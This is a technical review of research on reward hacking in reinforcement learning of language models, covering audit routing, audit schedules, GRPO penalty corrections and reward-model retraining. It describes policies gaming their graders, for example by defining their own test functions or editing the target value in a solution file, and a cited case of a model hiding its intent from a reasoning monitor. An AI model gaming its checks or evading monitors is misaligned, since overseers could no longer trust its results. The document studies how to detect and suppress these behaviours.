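Routing by uncertainty never sends the judge a response that the reward model scores wrongly but with high confidence. On the hard part of RM-Bench, routing was 13.6 points less accurate than the judge alone, even though 44.1% of all pairs in the benchmark went to the judge. Some of the remaining errors must have been on pairs whose uncertainty was below the routing threshold.

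Like Zhang and colleagues' embedding measure, SNGP assigns low uncertainty to hacks that resemble the training data. If thousands of training comparisons favoured answers with headings, a neatly formatted answer with an invented citation may never reach the judge.

Estimating uncertainty from the score has the same weakness. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated the squared error as g(1 − g), where g is the cheap rater's probability that a response is good. A hack rated at 99% is then only a fifth as likely to be checked as a response rated at 50%.

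Training can make this blind spot larger. When the judge penalises hacks in the region where the reward model is uncertain, hacks still get a high reward only where the reward model is confident. Training then pushes the policy towards those hacks, while results on the routed checks steadily improve.

A developer can guard against this by also sending the judge a small random share of the confident pairs. At the middle training threshold, Xu and colleagues' judge received about 138 of the 1,536 pairs in each batch. If seven of those calls went to random pairs below the threshold, and the reward model were wrong on 10% of such pairs, the developer would have a 97.5% chance of seeing at least one error within five batches.

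Choosing a tenth of the judge calls at random would lower accuracy only slightly. With 10.7% of RM-Bench pairs sent to the judge, uncertainty routing raised accuracy by 3.6 points and random routing by 2.0, so the loss would be roughly 0.16 points. The random calls also give every response a known, positive chance of being checked, which an unbiased average requires. They are meant for measurement and can't be expected to suppress hacks by themselves. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that purely random audits failed to suppress hacks at a budget where targeted audits succeeded.

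### A cheap judge that improves with calibration

So far, the cheap evaluator has stayed fixed or got worse, but a judge can also become more accurate as the developer calibrates it. In that case, spending a little more on the cheap judge may avoid an expensive check. *Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, May 2026) studies this choice as a multi-fidelity bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a developer repeatedly chooses among options of unknown average value, such as candidate policies, and learns about each only by trying it. In the multi-fidelity version, each trial can use a cheap or an expensive evaluator.

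Their algorithm, TACC, repeats three steps:

1. For each option, calculate an upper limit on its true value from each evaluator. The expensive limit is the observed average plus a margin for sampling error, G. The cheap limit adds a second margin, B, for the judge's remaining bias, which shrinks with use.
2. Take the lower of the two limits for each option, and choose the option for which this value is highest.
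3. Use the cheap judge while G is still at or above a threshold. After that, continue with it only if a limited number of further queries would reduce B enough. Otherwise, use the expensive evaluator.

The extra cheap queries for one option can never cost more in total than a single expensive query. Suppose the best policy is correct 80% of the time, and another policy has a cheap average of 70%, with G at 3 points and B at 9. The second policy's upper limit is 82%, so it could still be the best. If 50 more cheap queries reduce B to 5 points, the limit drops to 78% or less, which rules that policy out. At the main experiment's prices, those 50 queries cost 50 units, while one expensive query costs 500.

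That experiment compared four simple policies for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Lu and colleagues measured regret, which is the sum over all queries of the query's price times the gap between the chosen policy and the best one. Average regret over 200 runs was 4,023 for TACC, 5,201 for the same method without the extra cheap queries, and 5,083 with expensive queries alone. But the paper reports paired differences of 561 and 619 for this setting, about half of what these averages imply, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

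The improving judge in this test was a formula, and the algorithm received a correct limit on the judge's bias. Lu and colleagues also trained a real judge on increasing amounts of data. Its average error in rating policies fell from 17.6 percentage points with 32 examples to 3.2 with 1,024, then fluctuated. With these judges, TACC beat using expensive queries alone, but its advantage over the version without extra cheap queries was within the noise. Always using the improving cheap judge gave the lowest regret at the largest budget.

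The method is better suited to choosing among finished checkpoints than to use during training. It assumes that each option's true value stays constant and that the cheap judge's bias shrinks at a known rate. During training, the policy changes and may learn to exploit the judge, so the bias can grow instead of shrinking. Calibrating a real judge also usually takes expensive labels, whose cost the method does not count separately.

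### Fixed intervals and checks triggered by change

The simplest schedule is a fixed interval, and its best length depends on the price of an audit. Suppose an audit costs c, overoptimisation begins once every T steps on average, and each training step after that wastes d. With an audit every m steps that always detects the problem, the average delay is m/2. The expected cost per step is

c/m + dm/(2T),

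which is lowest at

m = √(2cT/d).

Suppose T is 400 steps and d is $20. An audit with 200 human reviews at $5 each costs $1,000, and the best interval is 200 steps. If a searching judge reviews the responses instead, at 3.5 cents each, the audit costs $7 and the best interval is about 17 steps. Both intervals are too long if one audit often misses the problem.

Policies do not change at a constant speed, so a developer can also start an audit when the KL divergence from the last audited checkpoint reaches a set threshold. The developer can estimate this divergence by comparing the probabilities of new responses under both versions of the policy. If it is below 0.02 nats, the earlier limit of √(KL/2) means that the hack rate can't have changed by more than 10 percentage points.

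That guarantee requires frequent audits. If a policy moves 150 nats from its start in 600 steps, with the square root of the divergence growing steadily, it covers 0.02 nats in about 7 steps, so the run would need more than 80 audits. A larger threshold requires fewer audits, but then it only determines how often to audit and no longer gives a useful limit on the hack rate.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for taking distance into account. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, they predicted how changes to a reward model would affect the gap, using responses from partly trained policies:

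change in gap ≈ κ × Cov(gap, change in reward).

Here κ is a constant, and the covariance is among responses to the same prompt. If the new reward model raises the scores of responses that already have large gaps, the gap should widen. The forecast ranked the edits almost perfectly over the next 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking of the team's artificial edits had reversed, but the ranking of real reward model upgrades had not. In an exploratory analysis, the reversal was related to how much further the policies had moved. A forecast from one checkpoint therefore needs to be updated, and sooner if the policy is changing quickly.

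An increase in proxy reward can also trigger an audit, since overoptimisation raises it by definition. But a small increase can accompany a large loss. If the pass rate in the earlier pass/fail example had risen by one point instead of ten, correct responses would have fallen from 48% to 40% of all responses, and a trigger set at a five-point gain would have missed it. There is little published evidence on which trigger works best, so it is safer to audit when either the divergence or the proxy gain reaches its threshold, and after a maximum number of steps even if neither does.

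### Forecasting when hacking will begin

A forecast can indicate when to make checks more frequent. Deng and colleagues built SimHack to predict, before training, the first step at which at least half of a policy's responses are hacks. For each prompt, the simulator keeps the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and any other result. It then repeats a simplified training loop:

1. Choose prompts in the order that the training plan specifies, and draw results at random from their current probabilities.
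2. Compute each result's advantage within its group, as GRPO does.
3. Update the probabilities for every prompt, including those not in the batch, because learning a hack on one problem can encourage it on others.

The team fitted the strength of these effects to 10 training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on programming problems. They then simulated eight training plans for a 4-billion-parameter model, 100 times each, and compared the results with real runs. The inputs for each plan included responses the larger model gave before training, but none it gave during training.

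| Method | Error in the median starting step | Rank correlation across plans | Loss for the early estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 | 0.079 |
| Five real runs of the same plan | 23.5% | 0.67 | 0.083 |

A simulator can do better than real runs here because the starting step varies between runs, so the median of five runs is noisy. The last column concerns the step by which hacking has taken over in a fifth of runs, which matters more than the median for scheduling checks. On that measure, SimHack was only slightly better than five real runs.

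The schedule of checks must change with the training plan. Hacking began earlier when there were more responses per prompt or when easy problems came first. Four problem orders that the team designed and selected with the simulator delayed the takeover by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders, so a better plan can postpone the need for some checks.

SimHack can't replace those checks because it needs reference runs on the same prompts, with every response classified as correct, a hack or neither. Deng and colleagues could run full tests on every program, but a developer limited to a small number of checks can't. The definition would also give a late warning, because hacks may do considerable damage long before they make up half of all responses.

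Measurements during training can update a forecast. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a probe score that rose before hacking became frequent. On average, the score crossed 0.35 near step 124, and sustained hacking, defined as a rate of 25%, began near step 164. By the time the score reached 0.55, only about 20 steps remained before sustained hacking. The score also helped predict future hacking among checkpoints with similar current hack rates. A developer who measured it every 50 steps could miss the entire 40-step warning, so measurements need to be more frequent than that. The 0.35 threshold comes from these runs and may not apply to others.

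Different hacks can also begin at different times in the same kind of task. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduced six kinds of hack and dated the start of each to the point where the reward gap and the shortcut behaviour were both large enough to count. Policies tended to exploit biases towards a certain tone or vocabulary early, while self-praise appeared later. A developer therefore needs to keep checking for other hacks even after dealing with the first one on schedule.

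## Using the results of expensive checks to correct training

When an audit finds a hack, the developer can give that response the reward for failing, or a lower one as a penalty. The developer can also make the correction larger to account for unaudited hacks, or use the result to retrain the reward model. The best choice isn't obvious, because training uses advantages rather than rewards, and a response's advantage depends on the rewards of the other responses in its group. In October 2026, Li and colleagues compared several of these corrections in GRPO training with a cheap pass/fail test.

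### Removing a hack's reinforcement or reversing it

In one of the team's tasks, a response gets a reward of 1.2 if it passes the cheap test and 0.2 if it is well formed but fails. Suppose the policy writes eight well-formed responses to a prompt, and four are hacks that pass while the other four fail. The mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.53 (the team divides by 7 rather than 8), so GRPO gives each hack an advantage of 0.5/0.53 = 0.94. The table shows what happens if an audit catches all four hacks and the developer changes their reward.

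| Reward for each hack | Group mean | Hack's advantage | Failure's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (unchanged) | 0.70 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 0.7 (partial discount) | 0.45 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 0.2 (same as a failure) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.8 (penalty) | −0.30 | −0.94 | +0.94 |

A hack is a failed response, so its accurate reward is 0.2. But assigning that reward makes all eight rewards in the group equal, so the group has no effect on the policy. The audit stops this group from reinforcing the hacks but doesn't discourage them, and unchecked groups continue to reinforce them. The partial discount has no effect here because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it.

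A reward of −0.8 reverses every advantage. It lies as far below the failure reward as the pass reward lies above it. With a for the pass reward and b for the failure reward, this reflected penalty is

2b − a = 2 × 0.2 − 1.2 = −0.8.

In this group, any reward below 0.2 would have nearly the same effect under GRPO because of the division. Without the division, a reward of −0.3 would produce only half the reversal, and a reward of −0.8 would produce an exact one. With or without the division, the reversal also reinforces the four failures, which are wrong too, because the group contains nothing better.

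The accurate reward works better when the group contains correct answers. If two of the four passes are correct and two are hacks, a reward of 0.2 gives the hacks an advantage of −0.54, and a reward of −0.8 gives them an advantage of −1.32. The difference between the two corrections therefore matters most on prompts where the policy can hack but can't yet solve the problem.

A learned reward model has no single failure reward to use as b in the formula. Li and colleagues also derive a version for mixed groups, in which the average reward of the other responses replaces b. In the earlier treaty example, the long, wrong answer D had a proxy reward of 6 and the others averaged 2, so D would get 2 × 2 − 6 = −2. That moves D from 3 points above the group mean to 3 points below it. The short, correct answer C, which got no reinforcement before, becomes the most strongly reinforced. The developer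 must first check every response in the group that might be a hack, because the average must exclude all hacks.

### Why groups with few passes come first

GRPO reinforces a pass more strongly when it is rare. In a group of K responses, k of which pass while the rest share one failure reward, each pass has an advantage of

√[(K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)].

The table gives the results for groups of 16.

| Passes in the group | Advantage of each pass | Sum over all passes |
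|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.56 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 7.7 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

An uncaught hack therefore gets more than four times as much reinforcement in a group with 2 passes as in a group with 12. Suppose all the passes are hacks and the developer can run 12 checks. Using them on six groups with 2 passes each and reversing those groups' advantages changes the total advantage of the hacks by 61.5, compared with 13.4 for doing the same with one group of 12 passes.

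The team's auditing rule sorts the groups in a batch by their number of passes and audits whole groups, starting with the fewest passes, until it has used the budget. If the next group has more passes than there are checks left, the rule audits it with a probability that makes the expected number of checks equal to the budget. Suppose four groups have 2, 3, 7 and 12 passes, and the budget is one third of all passes, or 8 checks. The rule audits the first two groups and has 3 checks left, so it audits the group with 7 passes with a probability of 3/7. Because the budget is a fraction of the passes, the rule uses fewer checks when the policy stops hacking and passes less often.

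By Theorem 1 in the paper, auditing the groups with the fewest passes first leaves the hacks with the lowest possible total advantage if the value of a check never increases with the number of passes. The value of a check is the expected fall in the hacks' total advantage from auditing a group, divided by the number of checks the audit takes. The proof treats the budget like a knapsack, which is best filled by starting with the items worth most per unit of weight. The theorem covers only rules that audit whole groups, choose them by their pass counts and give every caught hack the same reward.

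The condition can fail when groups with few passes contain mostly correct answers and groups with many passes contain mostly hacks. The first checks then find few hacks. On batches from the team's own tasks, the rule was optimal in 123 of 144 cases and very close to optimal in the rest.

A developer who wants precise estimates would instead target groups with more passes. Li and colleagues say that Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026) do this because it reduces the variance of the estimated training signal.

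### Results in two coding environments

The experiments started from policies that had already learned to hack and trained them for another 40 steps.

| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-4B, training a small adapter | Qwen2.5-3B, training all weights |
| Batch | 16 prompts, 16 responses each | 32 prompts, 8 responses each |
| Hacks at the start | 24.2% of responses | 25.4% of responses |
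| Pass and failure rewards | 3.5 and 0.5 | 1.2 and 0.2 |
| Reflected penalty | −2.5 | −0.8 |
| Budget | 33% of passes | 28% of passes |

In LeetCode, the policy solves programming problems. The cheap test is flawed because the grader runs the response's own test function if the response defines one. A hack is a response that passes this way but fails the problem's real tests. In Countdown-Code, the policy must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The usual hack changes the target in the solution file to match the expression's value. The expensive check compares the expression with the original numbers and target.

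The next table gives the LeetCode results with the reflected penalty. Late hacking is the percentage of responses in the last ten steps that were hacks. Each range covers three random seeds, but the setting without audits was run only once.

| What the developer checks | Late hacking | Expensive checks per run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.4% | 0 |
| Single passes at random | 45.6% to 55.8% | about 2,650 |
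| Whole groups in random order | 36.3% to 51.7% | about 2,580 |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0.0% to 0.2% | about 1,350 |

All three auditing rules used the same penalty and could check the same fraction of passes, but only the last one suppressed hacking. It did so within about ten steps, so it needed only about half as many checks. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of its checks caught a hack, compared with 44% to 46% for groups in random order.

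The difference carried over to held-out problems, where policies from the random-order runs hacked in 49% to 62% of responses and those from the fewest-first runs in at most 0.3%. The share of correct answers was about the same under both rules. Late in training, 84% to 95% of the random-order policies' responses defined their own tests, whether or not they needed to. On easy problems these responses usually passed the real tests too, so they counted as correct. On the hardest third of one set of held-out problems, nearly 32% were hacks, compared with about 2% on the easiest third. A developer who measured only accuracy, or tested only on easy problems, would have missed most of this change.

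Even checking every pass can fail to eliminate hacking when hacks receive the accurate reward of 0.5. When the team tried this, late hacking in the three seeds was 1.4%, 8.4% and 21.1%. Correct answers that defined their own tests still earned the full reward, which sustained the habit of defining tests. Checking every pass with the penalty of −2.5 eliminated hacking in all three seeds.

The size of the reward also determined whether choosing which groups to audit by their pass counts helped. In single runs that audited eight groups per step, late hacking under the accurate reward was 46% when auditing the groups with the fewest passes and 42% when auditing random groups. With the reflected penalty, auditing the groups with the fewest passes reduced late hacking to 0.04%. Under the accurate reward, hacking spread into groups with many passes, which the rule rarely selected, and the share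 of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%.

Random selection also failed in one run on Countdown-Code. Late hacking was 50.1% when groups were checked in random order and 0.08% when those with the fewest passes were checked first. Random order required 69% more checks and, in this task, lowered accuracy on held-out problems by 5.3 percentage points.

### When the budget is too small

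Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first suppressed hacking in LeetCode when the budget covered 20% of passes, but not when it covered only 10%. The hacking rate late in training was below 0.3% in both seeds with the larger budget, compared with 40% and 45% with the smaller one. With the smaller budget, the penalties in the audited groups could not outweigh the reinforcement of hacking in all the other groups.

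Enlarging the corrections can make up for running fewer checks. When the team multiplied the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1, late hacking fell to 0.04% with a 10% budget. That run used 456 checks, compared with 1,385 for the unscaled rule with a 33% budget. The factor of 3.1 came from a sample of responses to about 1,000 prompts with known verdicts, so a developer with few checks would have to guess the factor or run more checks to measure it.

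A heavier penalty of −11.5 was less reliable. At the same 10% budget, it reduced hacking to 2% by about step 20, but hacking was back at 10% in the last five steps and reached 45% within ten steps of continued training. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which limits the effect of a larger penalty within any one group.

Hacking is also harder to correct when auditing starts late. In another single run, the team began auditing at step 120 of the original training instead of step 80. With a 20% budget, the fewest-first rule left late hacking at 31%, although the same budget had almost eliminated it when auditing began at step 80. Hacking had presumably spread too far by step 120, which suggests that developers should act on the first hacks they find.

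### Making a caught hack stand for unchecked ones

Auditing 28% of passes at random leaves about 72% of the hacks with their full reward. Inverse-propensity weighting compensates by dividing each correction by the probability p of a check. If c is the reward that a hack should get, a caught hack instead gets

a + (c − a)/p = 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94.

A hack's average reward is then 0.28 × (−5.94) + 0.72 × 1.2 ≈ −0.8, the same as if the developer checked everything. If the advantage is just the reward minus the group mean, the average update is also the same, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages.

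GRPO's division by the standard deviation breaks this equality. Suppose an audit of individual passes catches only one hack in the earlier group of four hacks and four failures. The caught hack's reward of −5.94 makes the standard deviation so large that its advantage is only −2.42. With eight responses, no penalty can push it below −2.47. The penalty also lowers the mean, which gives the three uncaught hacks advantages of +0.59 each, so training reinforces them more than the failures, which get +0.17. Averaged over all possible audit outcomes, training on this group still slightly favours hacking. In Countdown-Code, the hacking rate late in training was 19.1% with the division and 0.8% without it, in one run each.

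Sakib and colleagues avoid the problem by correcting the advantages instead of the rewards, as Li and colleagues describe. The developer audits a whole group with probability q and computes each response's advantage twice, once from the cheap rewards and once from the corrected ones. If the group was audited, the response gets

cheap advantage + (corrected advantage − cheap advantage)/q.

If the developer doesn't audit a group, its responses keep the advantages computed from the cheap evaluator. In the example, a hack's advantage is +0.94 under the cheap evaluator and −0.94 under the expensive one. With an audit probability of q = 0.28, the hack gets 0.94 − 1.87/0.28 = −5.75 if the developer audits the group and +0.94 if not. The average is −0.94, the same as under a full audit, but the standard deviation is 3.0, so any single update can be far from the average.

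### The accuracy cost of noisy corrections

This noise reduced accuracy in Countdown-Code. The table compares each method with the fewest-first rule. Policies trained with that rule solved about 52% of 1,000 held-out problems in the two seeds with available figures. The target for every method was the reflected penalty of −0.8. Check counts are either averages over three seeds or come from a single run.

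| Method | Seeds | Late hacking | Held-out accuracy against fewest-first | Expensive checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first | 3 | below 1% | – | 1,400 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting, no division | 3 | below 1% | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower | 1,310 |
| Group-level correction, equal probabilities | 3 | 0.4% to 2.2% | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower | about 1,400 |
| Group-level correction, higher probabilities for fewer passes | 1 | 0.3% | 1.2 points lower | 1,500 |
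| Every pass checked | 3 | below 2% | 2.1 points higher to 2.2 lower | 4,990 |

Both unbiased methods stopped the hacking, so a developer who watched only the hack rate would have missed their loss of accuracy. Their average update is the same as a full audit's, at least on a fixed batch, and the full audit was about as accurate as the fewest-first rule. The loss must therefore come from the random variation around that average or from the choice of groups. Raising the audit probability for groups with few passes recovered most of the lost accuracy. Li and colleagues have not identified which part of the randomness causes the loss.

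The fewest-first rule, by contrast, avoids the enormous corrections, but its average update is biased because hacks in unaudited groups keep their positive advantages. In these runs, consistent updates in roughly the right direction worked better than noisy updates that were right on average.

Some policies from the noisier runs also wrote answers that exceeded the length limit, but the limit doesn't explain the lower accuracy. When the team let the policies finish those answers, only 9 of 1,779 from inverse-propensity weighting and 7 of 1,863 from the group-level correction were correct.

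The fewest-first rule's advantage over equal-probability group correction may be specific to the task. In LeetCode, equal-probability group correction left late hacking at 0.1%, 0.2% and 3.4%, and the two methods had indistinguishable accuracy on held-out problems. But accuracy hardly changed in LeetCode even when hacking was widespread, so the accuracy comparison could easily have missed a difference.

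The single run with unequal probabilities also required more checking than the table shows. The 1,500 checks listed don't include the complete verdicts on 5,250 passes that the team had used to choose the probabilities.

### Predicting the outcome from the starting policy

The total advantage of the hacks can also be used to predict how much hacking there will be late in a run. The team took the starting policy's responses to about 1,000 prompts and calculated the total advantage the hacks would have under a given audit rule. If the total was negative, they predicted late hacking below 2%, and if it was positive, at least 10%. The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance. The other three of those 16 ended between the two thresholds, at 2.2%, 3.4% and 7.9%.

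Only the sign of the total was informative. In the run from step 120, a more complex rule that audited parts of groups produced a more negative total than the fewest-first rule, but ended with 48% late hacking, compared with 31% for the fewest-first rule. The total adds up advantages and ignores how the responses interact through the policy's shared weights. The team also did not compare the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as predicting success whenever the budget exceeded a fixed level.

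The experiments cover two environments and models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Each main run lasted 40 steps, so hacking might return over longer training. Li and colleagues chose a small budget for the full tests, although the tests took little computation, and treated their verdicts as reliable. If an expensive judge sometimes accepts hacks, the penalties could push the policy towards the hacks the judge misses.

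### The projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues add a second term to the update without changing the rewards. Their impossibility results imply that any guaranteed correction needs information from outside the training record, and the audits supply this information.

As in the analysis of pass/fail rewards, g is the gradient of the pass rate p. Let h be the gradient of the hack probability p_H, the fraction of all responses that are hacks. The obvious correction, subtracting a multiple of h from the update, can make correct answers less likely as well as hacks, because both depend on the same weights and often share features, such as the right output format.

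The projected audit correction first removes the part of h that points along g:

h⊥ = h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) g.

The weights then move in the direction g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction. Because h⊥ is at right angles to g, the pass rate grows as fast as it would without the correction:

p′ = ‖g‖².

The hack probability changes at the rate

p_H′ = g · h − λ‖h⊥‖².

Every pass is either correct or a hack, so the probability of a correct response changes at the rate p′ − p_H′. Anything the correction takes from the hacks goes to correct responses. Theorem 5.1 follows: hacks become rarer and correct responses more common whenever

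λ‖h⊥‖² > g · h.

The right-hand side is the speed at which ordinary training increases hacking, and the correction must outweigh it.

In an invented example with two weights, g = (1, 0) and h = (0.5, 0.3), so h⊥ = (0, 0.3) and λ must exceed 0.5/0.09 ≈ 5.6. The table gives the rates of change for λ = 6.

| Update | Pass rate | Hacks | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: g | +1.00 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
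| Without projection: g − 6h | −2.00 | −1.54 | −0.46 |
| With projection: g − 6h⊥ | +1.00 | −0.04 | +1.04 |

The unprojected correction removes hacks much faster but takes correct responses with them.

The theorem also limits the hacked share q, the fraction of passes that are hacks, over a longer period. Suppose the pressure of ordinary training on the log odds of a hack never exceeds D, and ‖h⊥‖²/p never falls below κq for some positive constant κ. Then

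q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + [D/(4λκ)] (1 − e^(−λκt)).

The influence of the initial share fades, and the limit approaches D/(4λκ), which is 10% if D is 0.2 and λκ is 0.5. A stronger correction lowers the limit.

These guarantees require exact gradients, a cheap test that never rejects a correct answer, and audits that cover every hack the policy might write. With partial audits, the developer can estimate h by inverse-propensity weighting, but this adds noise here too.

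Another weakness is that, for a given λ, the correction is usually weakest when hacks have already replaced nearly all correct responses. Since g is the sum of the gradients for hacks and correct responses, the part of h orthogonal to g is the negative of the part of the correct-response gradient orthogonal to g. The correct-response gradient usually shrinks as correct responses become rare, and the correction shrinks with it.

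Moya and colleagues first tested the method on contextual bandits, small problems in which a policy chooses from a fixed list of responses to each prompt. Correct responses, hacks and rejected responses each started with a probability of one third. Ordinary training increased hacking, as did training with a penalty on the size of the reward gradient. The unprojected correction at first reduced both hacks and correct responses, while the projected correction reduced hacks and increased correct responses throughout. With a neural network policy, hacking stayed high when audits covered only a small fixed part of the hacks, but fell close to zero with wider coverage.

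The team then returned to the digit-replacement task, where GRPO's answers had passed 99.4% of the time but had been correct only 2.2% of the time. The test results are averages over five seeds.

| Training | Passes checked | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction | all | 97.2% | 1.7% |
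| With unprojected correction | all | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| With projected correction | one in four | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| With unprojected correction | one in four | 96.1% | 3.4% |

With one check for every four passes, the projected correction needed an average of 72 checks per run instead of 293. The projection did not change the final result, but it sped up learning. When every pass was checked, 85% of answers were correct after 5 of the 20 rounds with the projection, compared with 66% without it. The team tested this on a model with half a billion parameters and an easy task, and made every correction at least as large as the optimiser's own step.

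The method did badly in Countdown-Code. When Li and colleagues applied the original version while training all the weights, it ruined the policy within one step, so they adapted the projection to their optimiser. Late hacking then reached 64.8% with the projection and 15.2% without it, compared with 0.08% for the fewest-first rule. They point out that the cheap rewards stay unchanged, so each GRPO step continues to reinforce hacks, and the projection prevents the correction from directly opposing that reinforcement. They ran each version only once, and the theorem's guarantees don't cover the adapted method. But Countdown-Code is the harder of the two language model tests, and the projection didn't improve the final policy in either.

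### Retraining the reward model

The corrections described so far change the update for particular responses or in a single step, but they don't fix the cheap evaluator's faults. If the evaluator is a learned reward model, the developer can retrain it on the audit results, which also changes its scores for responses that nobody checked.

To correct training, the developer turns the result of each expensive check into a comparison between two responses. In the treaty example, an expensive check ranks the short, correct answer C above the long, wrong answer D, but the reward model scores D three points higher. This pair adds log(1 + e³) = 3.05 to the reward model's loss, about ten times as much as a pair that it ranks correctly by one point. Training therefore raises C's score relative to D's and lowers the scores of other responses that resemble D. However, because D is also longer than C,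 the reward model could learn to penalise length instead of false claims. Adding pairs that match in length but differ in accuracy would reduce this risk.

Wolf and colleagues studied repeated retraining under controlled conditions. Each of their four rounds had three steps:

1. The latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters marked the better response in each pair.
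2. A new reward model with 70 million parameters learned from the comparisons.
3. PPO trained a policy with 410 million parameters against the new reward model for 6,000 steps.

The team tried training the reward model on only the latest round's comparisons, on all those collected so far, and on a sample from every round that kept the total constant. Each option requires the same number of new expensive judgements, because the old ones have already been collected. Using all the comparisons worked best, especially when the policy was between 50 and 200 nats from its starting point, but it makes training the reward model take longer in every round.

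Fresh comparisons helped even without more data. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances even when the reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round. The improvement therefore came from labelling the kind of responses that an optimised policy writes.

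Combining the reward models from different rounds was less useful. Averaging their scores or their weights gave about the same results as using only the newest model, and averaging scores also required running several models during training. With larger reward models (160 million parameters), by the fourth round both averaging scores and taking the lowest score came close to the results of pooling all the comparisons. The small models may have been too inaccurate for combining them to help.

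For most methods, the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth whichever options the team chose. Each new reward model stays fixed while the next policy trains against it, so training can exploit that model's remaining errors before the next labels arrive.

The gold model labelled ordinary pairs from the latest policy, not hacks found by an audit. Retraining on targeted audits might correct a known fault with fewer labels, but the reward model would then learn from an unrepresentative set of responses. Adding the audited pairs to the pooled comparisons, instead of replacing the pool with them, would preserve what the reward model had already learned about ordinary answers.

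## How detection holds up when the policy exploits the checks

When training penalises the hacks that a check catches, the hacks it misses get higher reward by comparison. Further training then favours the missed hacks, so a detector that worked on past runs may fail on the policy's later outputs.

### Drift, evasion and attack

The risk that a policy will evade the detector depends on what training rewards. In a drifting run, the policy starts exploiting the reward model's errors while the detector only writes to a log. A hack gets the same reward whether or not the detector flags it, so training doesn't favour hacks that are hard to detect. In an evasive run, the detector's output affects the reward through a penalty, a filter or a rule that decides which responses to audit, so hacks that the detector misses get more reward than hacks it catches. In an attack, someone trains a model or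 runs a search to find responses that get a high reward without triggering the detector.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of a common kind of hack and 5% of a rare kind, and the common kind makes up 90% of hacks in past runs. In a test on those runs, the detector catches 86% of hacks. If a penalty then removes the reward gain from the common kind, and the rare kind grows to 90% of the remaining hacks, the same detector catches only 14%.

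Subtracting a penalty from the reward produces a new proxy. If D is the detector's estimate of the probability that a response is a hack, the policy now maximises

proxy reward − λD.

With λ = 5, a change of wording that lowers D from 0.9 to 0.1 earns 4 points, even if the answer is no better. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model optimised against a monitor of its written reasoning learned to hide its intent. The new proxy can still be an improvement if it is easier for the policy to learn to stop hacking than to disguise the hacks, but only experiments can show whether it is.

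### Frequent audits and rare severe ones

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues added audits to the runs in which a Qwen policy trained against a Qwen proxy. They audited each response with probability p. An unaudited response received its proxy reward, and an audited one received

gold reward − F × max(0, gap − τ),

where F sets the size of the fine. The tolerance τ was the 90th percentile of the gap in the starting policy's responses, so only unusually large gaps led to a fine.

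Gary Becker's 1968 economic model of crime predicts that a rare, heavy fine deters as well as a frequent, light one if the expected fine is the same. To test this, the team kept the expected fine, p × F, at 1 and varied the probability p from 2% to 20%. In short pilot runs, an expected fine of 1 had closed 44% of the difference in average gap between training without audits and training on gold reward alone, while smaller expected fines had closed at most 20%.

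The audits feed gold reward into training, so gold reward is no longer a neutral measure of the result. The team therefore used two Gemma 4 models that played no part in training to compare the final policy's responses with the starting policy's on 300 prompts. Each setting ran for 600 steps, with two or three seeds. The capture index is again the share of the proxy gain not matched by a gain in gold reward.

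| Training | Responses checked | Comparisons won against the starting policy | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Random audits, F = 50 | 2% | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Random audits, F = 20 | 5% | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Random audits, F = 5 | 20% | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Random audits, no fine | 5% | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Targeted audits, F = 20 | 8.2% | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Gold reward for every response | 100% | 75.7% | −0.26 |
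| Length penalty | 0% | 60.4% | 0.60 |
| Lower score of two proxies | 0% | 61.4% | 0.22 |

With the expected fine held constant, the win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the rise came between audit frequencies of 2% and 5%.

Equal expected fines do not produce equal expected rewards, which may explain part of this result. Averaged over audited and unaudited cases, a response receives

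gold reward + (1 − p) × gap − max(0, gap − τ).

Above the tolerance, widening the gap by one point without changing quality lowers the reward by 0.02 points at p = 2% and 0.20 points at p = 20%. Below the tolerance, it raises the reward by 0.98 and 0.80 points respectively. More frequent audits leave less to gain from exploiting the proxy because they replace more proxy rewards with gold ones.

The team tested the effect of replacing proxy rewards with gold rewards by auditing 5% of responses without a fine. This raised the win rate by 1.4 points over no audits, compared with 4.3 points with a fine, so the team attributes most of the benefit to deterrence. It did not run this control at a 20% audit rate, where gold rewards replace four times as many proxy rewards.

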